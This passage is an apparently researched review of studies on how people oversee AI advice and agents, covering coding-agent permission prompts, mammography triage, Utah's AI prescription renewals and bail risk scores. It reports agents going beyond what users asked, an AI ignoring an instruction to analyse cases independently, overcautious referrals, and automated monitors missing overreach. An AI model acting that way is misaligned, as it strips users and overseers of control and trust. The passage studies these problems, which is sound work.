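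Showing people the AI's confidence has had mixed results. It made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the remedies that had no effect, though they base this on a single study. Mishra and colleagues cite other experiments in which people relied on AI more selectively once they knew how likely each answer was to be correct. A confidence score can help only if it is lower when the AI is wrong. If the shop's agent is 95% confident about a refund because it overlooked an earlier refund, the score will make the clerk less likely to check for one.

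### Answering before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* designs make people think before they accept an answer. For example, a clerk may have to judge a claim before seeing the AI's recommendation, so the clerk can't simply copy it. Raees and Papangelis count cognitive forcing and second opinions among the few remedies that improved reliance. Cognitive forcing takes effort, and judging first gives people an answer of their own to defend, which could make them reject good advice as well as bad.

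*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group worked alone, then gave the AI their answers, read its comparison of their answers with its own analysis, and could revise what they had written.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
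| Physicians before they saw the AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first and then revised | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could be chance. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which counts against answering first as a general rule. The AI was better than the physicians at these cases, so protecting their first impressions could lower their scores more than raise them. The trial included no planted errors, and answering first might have worked better if it had.

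The order also affected the AI. Its instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view, but the transcripts suggested that it drew on the answers it had received. A second opinion formed this way partly repeats the first. If the shop wants an independent check, the agent should judge the claim without seeing the clerk's answer.

### Pay and feedback

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether people would resist the AI's wrong answers if they had more reason to. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. The others got neither these rewards nor the feedback. The table shows the share of questions that each group answered correctly.

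| Group | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

On the questions where they consulted the AI, people given pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the unrewarded group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers. A good remedy should do both, which the explanations in the car-price experiment did not. Yet wrong advice still lowered their performance by almost 19 points compared with working alone, a larger drop than in the unrewarded group.

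The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Both would be hard to reproduce at work, because the shop would first have to find out which of its clerk's decisions were correct, and complaints reveal only some of the mistakes.

In a second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy on questions without the AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with the time limit followed wrong advice about as often as people without the limit, but those who rejected the advice were less likely to find the right answer. A clerk with ten seconds per claim might therefore recognise that a recommendation is odd and still make the wrong decision.

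### What planted errors and short tasks leave open

Real errors may be too rare to study in an hour, so researchers plant them at high rates. They planted errors in about half of the answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments, half of the cases in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, and 12 of 40 mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. If the physicians in Pakistan had received flawed advice in one case out of 20 rather than one in two, and had been equally bad at spotting it, their average loss would have been about 1.4 points instead of 14. An AI that accurate might well have helped them overall. But frequent errors may keep people alert, as in the simulator experiments, so the loss with rarer errors could be larger than 1.4 points.

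High error rates also make reasonable behaviour look careless. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year and found it nearly always right has good reason to accept a confident answer to a short puzzle. They can't know that the researcher has instructed it to give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave themselves say surrender can be sensible when the AI is better than the person.

The kind of error matters as much as the error rate. Shaw and Nave planted wrong answers that people already find tempting. Other planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes, which can depend on facts that neither the model nor the person has. The car-price and radiology experiments avoided this problem by using the models' own errors, although the car-price experiment set how often those errors appeared.

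Most of the people in this research have little at stake and little knowledge of the task. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed relied on novices and seven used a simulated AI. Participants in the car-price experiment typically finished in 17 minutes and never learned whether they had been right. A clerk who works with one agent for a year could learn which claims it tends to get wrong and check those more closely, but could also stop checking after seeing a thousand sound recommendations in a row.

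## Experiments in which AI agents act under human approval

An agent that acts can delete a file or pay the wrong customer before anybody looks, whereas bad advice does no harm until somebody follows it. A person can intervene by editing the agent's plan before it starts, approving each step, or checking the result. These methods catch different mistakes. If a shop's agent plans to refund a customer who asked for a new kettle, the clerk can see the error in the plan. If the plan is right but the agent enters $600 instead of $60, the clerk can't see the error until the agent reaches that step.

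### Editing the plan or approving the steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the first two controls separately. Its analysis covers 248 people who completed six everyday tasks online with an agent based on GPT-3.5, in a simulation with no real money. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each step into an action such as a payment. One group had to accept whatever the agent did. A second could approve, correct or replace each action, a third could edit the plan, and a fourth could do both. The table shows how often each group ended with the right result.

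| Task | Original plan | No control | Approve steps | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
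| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put both trades in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. Approving steps couldn't fix this, because the agent never proposed the missing trade. People who could edit the plan could split the step in two, but few of them got the trades right.

In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who reviewed the steps sometimes corrected this mistake, but people who could only edit the plan could not. Of 717 runs with a top-rated plan, 235 still produced the wrong result.

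Both controls also let people spoil good work. The plan for the alarm task was already correct, yet success was 20 percentage points lower among people who could only edit the plan than among those with no control. He et al. conclude that involving people in the steps brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. The table supports this only weakly, since approving steps clearly helped on one task but barely changed the average.

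He and colleagues had also expected involvement to teach people when to trust the agent, but it didn't. Of the people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one, perhaps because the plans were neatly organised and covered most of the request. Some of this trust was reasonable, since the flawed plan for the credit card still led to the right payment 78% of the time without human help, but the researchers counted trust in it as a mistake. Involvement at either point made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

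GPT-3.5 is far behind current models. A better agent would leave people fewer mistakes to fix, but they could still damage a sound plan.

### Coding with an assistant or an agent

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of dividing programming work. Twenty students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used a coding agent spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, a coding agent, on the same type of task, such as fixing a bug in a large existing program. Copilot suggested code and answered questions, and the students did the rest. OpenHands edited files and ran programs by itself.

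The students solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with the agent. A correct solution took 25.1 minutes of the student's time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. With the agent's own working time included, the total was 27.9 minutes, so the agent took up less of the students' time but didn't produce correct solutions sooner. The time comparison is also based on few cases, because it includes only correct solutions.

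The students gave up control over individual steps and got more done, but they may have understood less of the work. Just over half said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although this result could be due to chance. They always ran the code themselves when using Copilot, but they often asked the agent to run it and explain what had changed, so their evidence came from the system they were checking. One student had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file.

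Chen and colleagues scored the final code but did not count how many of the agent's mistakes the students caught. Their results show that greater autonomy can improve the outcome, but not that the students supervised the agent well.

### Checking the finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested supervision more directly by giving 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes made a mistake that failed automatic tests, and sometimes made a mistake that the tests missed. People readily noticed the failed tests but often overlooked the mistakes that the tests missed, and they were often highly confident when they did so. Some ran only general checks that couldn't reveal the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

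Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found similar trouble with a web-browsing agent. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three got the right answer, so noticing the mistake did not give them effective control.

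For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants judged some finished answers with this display and others with a standard one, and half of the answers were wrong. Their accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the standard one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer right answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one. The green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed to this higher confidence, because a requirement got a tick whenever the agent recorded it as met, even if the agent was wrong.

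Waiting until the end to check can also waste time. A shopping agent that gets each step right 87.5% of the time has only a 34% chance of completing eight steps without a mistake. If it goes wrong at step two and the user checks after step eight, the user has to find the mistake and the agent has to redo everything from there. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that schedules checks during the task by weighing the time each check takes against the expected time to find a mistake and repeat the later steps.

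Zhou and colleagues tested scheduled checks with 48 people. The checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds compared with a single check at the end. They saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the scheduled checks. Six of the seven trials contained a mistake, however, so people had good reason to look for one. The study is therefore better evidence about when checking saves time than about whether people would notice a rare error.

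### The same tasks with more or less human authority

Wu and colleagues ran the 397 tasks in HAS-Bench at different levels of the Human Agency Scale, comparing agents working alone with agents working in partnership with a simulated person. GPT-4.1 played the person, and real people only checked a sample of the tasks. Because the simulated person always replied, the results don't show how an arrangement performs when a real person gets tired and stops reading.

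Partnership raised the task completion rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, gained nothing because it couldn't use the help. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 at a third level, at which the person leads, on two kinds of task.

| Tasks | Agent alone | Equal partnership | Person leads |
|---|---|---|---|
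| Coding (115) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research (30) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

In the last column, "person leads" means that the simulated person volunteered relevant information at a fixed point, so the gain may come from that information rather than from greater human authority. In this setting, the agent solved 27 tasks that it had failed under partnership and failed 13 that it had solved. Wu and colleagues attribute the 13 failures to interventions that came too early or distracted the agent.

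They also tested clarification, feedback and control over actions one at a time. In the 35 tasks with actions that needed authorisation, control alone prevented unauthorised actions in every task, clarification alone in 51% and feedback alone in 54%. But an action counted as authorised once the simulated person had approved it, so a person who approved everything would also have scored 100%. Control was never the best way to rescue tasks that the agent had failed alone. When the agent lacked information, clarification rescued 48% and control 33%. When the work needed repeated checking, feedback rescued 31% and control 17%.

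### One dangerous command among many prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports the largest experiment on whether people notice a harmful action in a permission prompt. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran if they did. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check that replaces most permission prompts in auto mode.

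| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

In this experiment, requiring both the check and a person's approval would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were a poor backup for it.

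Testers also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session. The share was about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but part of the decline could reflect which testers got that far. Anthropic does not report placing the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have tended to be the ones who clicked fastest. At a catch rate of 5%, the clerk in the earlier break-even example would cost the shop more than they saved, because they had to catch more than 10% of $5,000 errors to be worth the cost.

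The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. They could also reasonably have assumed that an environment built for a study was safe. A developer protecting a company's customer records would probably look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The lack of personal stakes seems likely to have had the stronger effect, so 13.6% is probably too low an estimate for developers with something to lose.

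Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and it reported the experiment while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The company designed the check, and the result depends on which commands count as clearly dangerous. A different selection might well have narrowed the gap, although a difference as large as 800 against 6 would be hard to explain by selection alone.

The experiment also didn't measure how often the check wrongly blocks commands. A check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The actual check appears to be more selective. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. A developer who reads every command carefully might miss fewer. The testers' results show that careful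 review can be rare, but they don't measure how well it works.

People did much better in a smaller experiment, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions involving email, purchases and the like. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven.

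Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers met one bad command among many routine ones. Yan's participants had also just practised judging examples, and their prompts described everyday consequences such as spending money. Prompts for coding agents are often harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble, of which 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

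### Where people have most influence

No experiment has compared all three points of control on the same tasks. On the present evidence, people have the most influence when they can edit the plan. Editing it was the only way to add the missing currency trade, but it also did the most damage to a task the agent would have completed. A person who approves steps can stop or change a bad action but has to notice it first, which Anthropic's testers seldom did. Checking the result works well when the failure is visible and the shop can undo it, but it comes too late for a payment that the shop can't recover.

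In daily use, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This fits the idea that people engage more with plans, although plans may also contain more to object to. The shop would probably do best to have the clerk review the agent's plan for unusual cases and approve only a few irreversible steps, such as large payments. The clerk should then check the results against something other than the agent's summary, such as the bank statement.

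### Who decides when software reviews the actions

When an automated check handles approvals, much of the person's authority moves to whoever writes the check's rules, because the writer decides what it should block. Yan tested what happens when users write the rules themselves. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

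This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, against about 54% for a group that relied on a model to review each action, mainly because they put off most decisions when they set their rules in advance. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which sent the decision back to them when the action came up. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. They answered about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but having fewer prompts didn't make them stricter.

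In Claude Code's auto mode, several parties help decide what the agent may do. Anthropic writes the fixed instructions that a reviewing model follows when it interprets an action and judges what counts as the user's permission. Users can specify which systems to trust, what to block and what to exempt. A company's administrators can choose the mode for everyone, turn auto mode off, or add prohibitions that a user's request can't override. Users can leave auto mode, if the company permits it, or run a blocked command themselves. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

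Authority over most individual actions therefore moves from the developer to Anthropic and the company's administrators, who decide on whole classes of actions at once. Many developers may never look at the default rules, which makes Anthropic's choices more important. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a comparison of five commercial agents that found users often have to choose between burdensome approvals and automated decisions that offer little transparency or control.

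Some of the authority goes to the reviewing model rather than to a person. Unlike the shop's $100 limit, a rule against doing more than the user asked for has to be interpreted. If a developer tells the agent to "clean up" some old work, the reviewing model has to judge whether that includes deleting the copies that colleagues use. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The people who wrote the rules had not made that decision, and the developer never saw it.

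## Trials and natural experiments in hospitals and courts

Two radiologists ordinarily read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening, although radiologists are scarce. A large trial there, MASAI, let an AI decide which mammograms got a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's final results in January 2026.

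The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups. In one group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

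In terms of the four-stage model, the AI automated part of the analysis stage. It also determined how many radiologists would read each scan, without anyone approving each choice. Radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests, and at least one of them read every scan, so the AI could not clear anyone by itself.

| Outcome | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
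| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | | 44% lower |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and the other figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. If workload means the number of readings, a 44% cut implies about one scan in eight still had two readers.

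*Interval cancers* are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Many of the cancers that readers miss show up this way. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but this was a difference of about 11 women between two groups of roughly 53,000 each and could be due to chance. The trial did show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure, which was its aim.

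The gain in detection is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have done any harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers the benefit genuine because most of the extra cancers were invasive but small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This inference is reasonable, but only longer follow-up can show whether it is correct.

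A hospital that copied MASAI would also have to recheck the arrangement whenever the software changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. With MASAI's rule unchanged, the update would have cut the share of these cancers that only one radiologist read from 12.9% to 6.5%. Both versions gave more than half of the interval cancers less than the top score, so only one radiologist would have read those scans.

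### Colonoscopy before and after AI

MASAI measured how radiologists performed with AI, but not how they would perform if it were taken away. A Polish study examined that question for colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* counts colonoscopy and breast screening among the tasks with the strongest evidence that AI helps.

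Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of AI in colonoscopy in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, and the date of an examination then determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after it. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

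| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of six percentage points in examinations without AI is unlikely to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to the AI's prompts may become less focused when they work without them. This resembles Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, but three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. A change of habit, such as waiting for the software to highlight something, could happen much faster and might be easier to reverse.

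The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 and suggested that tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. The patients may have differed too, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

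The last row of the table is another reason for caution, because doctors using AI found fewer adenomas than before. If the only change had been that doctors did worse without AI, those using it should have found at least as many. This suggests that busier clinics or healthier patients explain part of the drop in detection without AI, though loss of skill could still explain the rest. A better test would give AI to a randomly chosen half of a group of doctors for a year and then have all of them work without it.

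Even if the whole six-point drop came from AI, a hospital might gain from using it. Suppose results improve by six points when AI is on and worsen by six when it is off. The hospital would gain overall if it used AI in more than half of its examinations, but it would need a plan for days when the system failed.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Radiologists in MASAI and doctors in Poland made the final decision in every case, but Utah is testing whether an AI can make medical decisions alone. In January 2026, the state began letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for $4 each, and agreed not to enforce some licensing rules against it.

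The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. It lets the AI renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed provider has already written it and the drug is one of about 190 listed. The AI can't start or change a treatment, or renew a controlled substance. The patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle or label. The AI checks the prescription against pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health.

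The AI must refer a case to a physician if it finds conflicting information, a newer prescription with a different dose, signs of complications, or anything outside its guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. For the remaining cases, the agreement transfers authority in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review | Level on the 2000 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 5 |
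| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 7 |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% | 7, though physicians see few of the results |

Accounts of the phases differ. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first two limits as applying to each group of medicines separately, which would mean many more reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase two, but the agreement requires a review of every case in that phase.

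Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the programme's suspension in April. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials refused, because a physician was still approving every renewal. This was a good answer for phase one, but the purpose of the pilot is to remove that approval. In July physicians were still reviewing every order and the company expected to automate fully soon, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

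TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the first five months. Out of every 1,000 cases, they work out as follows:

- The AI recommended 720 renewals. Physicians agreed with 655 and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 65.
- It referred 280 cases to a physician. Physicians thought 193 of these referrals were appropriate and 87 were overcautious.

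In phase two, the AI would have sent all 720 renewals to the pharmacy before a physician could ask for anything, including 65 for which a physician wanted more information. Those 65 may still have been safe, since a blood test that a physician wants may turn out normal.

This problem is partly built into the pilot, because the AI can see which drugs a patient has collected but may have no access to test results or doctors' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Such gaps in the data also make physicians' agreement with the AI a weaker measure of safety. The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so they could agree with the AI and be wrong for the same reason.

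The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers requiring access to patients' health records, but recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or accept a free video appointment. It argues that doctors often renew prescriptions without looking closely at the records, and that pharmacists can already give emergency refills based on the dispensing history. But it concedes that records matter most for the chronic conditions that the pilot covers.

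The memorandum's main reassurance is that the list leaves out "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". This is hard to accept because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose safe use depends on blood tests, according to Nonalgorithmic. The memorandum itself proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list and testing the blood of patients who take chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

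An investigation by KUER, a Utah radio station, and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, summarised by Nonalgorithmic, published later figures. From January to September the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, and in 13 renewals both reviewing physicians disagreed with it on safety grounds. An error rate can't be calculated from those 13 without the total number of renewals that two physicians reviewed. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no harm to patients. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's data, and Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported in October that the state was bringing in outside evaluators.

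Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. The state did set minimums for a second company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate in its first five months would have fallen short of the 98% minimum, if the state counts agreement the same way for both companies.

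Even with a strict pass mark, the first 250 renewals are too few to reliably reveal rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 78% chance that none of those 250 will be. In phase three, reviewers who look at 10% of renewals can catch at most about 10% of the remaining errors, however carefully they read. By the time they catch one, the patient may already have taken the drug.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for such an error. Under the agreement, a physician can be the named prescriber for renewals without dealing with the patient, and the state will not discipline the physician merely for relying on the AI. Injured patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The memorandum proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for renewals. Until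 somebody accepts responsibility for renewals that no physician has read, the later phases have the kind of gap in responsibility that the tracing condition is meant to prevent.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

US judges decide whether to release or jail a defendant before trial. Many receive a computer's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit another crime, often with a recommendation. Judges may ignore this advice, so the system is at level 4 of the 2000 scale, the highest level that Parasuraman and colleagues recommended for risky decisions.

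It is difficult to measure whether judges are right to overrule an algorithm's recommendation, because researchers can see whether a person offends only if the judge releases them. When a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated how often defendants would offend if all of them were released. They did this by comparing judges who received similar cases, because courts assigned the cases more or less at random. For example, if judges who release 80% of low-risk defendants see 8 offences per 100 low-risk cases, and those who release 90% see 9, the trend suggests that a judge who released everyone would see 10. Researchers can therefore estimate that 10% of low-risk defendants would offend if released, counting those whom a particular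 judge jailed.

They can then compare each judge with an algorithm that jails the same number of people. Suppose there are 100 defendants, 80 with a low score and a 10% risk of offending if released, and 20 with a high score and a 40% risk. The algorithm jails the 20 with high scores, and 8 of the 80 others would be expected to offend. A judge also jails 20 people, but releases ten with high scores and jails ten with low scores. If the judge picks at random within each group, the expected number of offences rises to 11: 7 among the 70 released low scorers and 4 among the ten released high scorers. A judge who has useful information that the algorithm lacks could choose better and end up with fewer than 8.

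Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking but uninformative details. The method depends on the trend across judges continuing up to a judge who releases everybody, which no real judge does. It also counts only misconduct before trial, so a judge who releases a risky defendant to care for a child may appear to have made a mistake.

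Kosuke Imai and colleagues used a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance determined whether a judge saw a risk assessment. Because the two groups of defendants should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released, researchers can calculate how many extra detentions were unnecessary without knowing what any one jailed person would have done. Suppose that judges without the assessment release 800 of 1,000 defendants, 200 of whom offend, while judges with it release 700 of 1,000, 180 of whom offend. The judges with the assessment jailed 100 more people and prevented 20 offences, so about 80 of the extra detentions were unnecessary.

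In the team's preliminary results, published in 2023, the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' behaviour. A later analysis of the trial, led by Eli Ben-Michael, found that the assessment did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. Following the assessment automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

That last result does not necessarily contradict Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases constant and examined who chose the better people to release. The Wisconsin analysis evaluated the assessment's recommendations unadjusted, so being too harsh overall also counted against them. An algorithm can be good at ranking defendants and still recommend bail for too many of them. The two studies also covered different courts and different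 algorithms.

### Advice as cover for the judge

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without giving the judge new information. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied Kentucky judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations had this kind of effect even when the risk predictions stayed the same.

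In Albright's interpretation, a recommendation means less blame for a judge who makes a mistake, because a judge who releases somebody who then commits a crime can point out that the official advice was to release them. If this is right, whoever writes the rule that turns a risk score into a recommendation has some power over the outcome, even though judges keep all the decision authority.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow algorithmic advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates hardly changed. In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, pay and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong answers, but those participants learned about every mistake. Voters hear about released defendants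 who commit crimes and never about jailed ones who would have been harmless, so their scrutiny rewards caution more than accuracy.

### Why the new division worked in some places

Judges kept more authority than anyone else in these studies, but most of them used it badly. In the MASAI trial, software could remove the second radiologist from most scans, and screening found more cancers with about the same rate of false alarms. How much authority people keep therefore seems a poor guide to whether a division of work will succeed.

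The kind of decision handed to the machine probably matters more. In MASAI, the software directed radiologists' attention, and a person still examined every scan, though a low score could mean that one radiologist read it instead of two. In phase three of the Utah pilot, physicians will usually not see a renewal that the AI wrongly classifies as routine. The courts had a different problem, because judges could overrule the algorithm in any case but had no indication of when their own knowledge would improve on it.

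People also need a way to discover the errors they miss. The Swedish researchers could use interval cancers as a check that didn't depend on the AI or on radiologists agreeing with each other. Judges get no such feedback about the people they jail, which may be why years of experience don't make most of them good at overruling the algorithm. In Utah, physicians' agreement with the AI is a weak check as long as both rely on the same incomplete information.

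These explanations are tentative because the settings differ in many other ways. MASAI may have worked mainly because its software was good at finding cancer, and predicting crime may be harder. Utah could learn more by having physicians with access to full medical records judge a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's answer. It could also compare hospital admissions among Doctronic's patients with those among similar patients who renew through their own doctors.

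## Usage records and surveys of who decides

Companies that sell AI agents hold records of millions of sessions in which people did their own work rather than tasks set by researchers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) used such records to estimate who makes the decisions when people program with Claude Code. The study covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

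A language model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions in it. It sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. It then attributed each decision to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

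In a typical session, the person and Claude each took about four turns, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt. The number was about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

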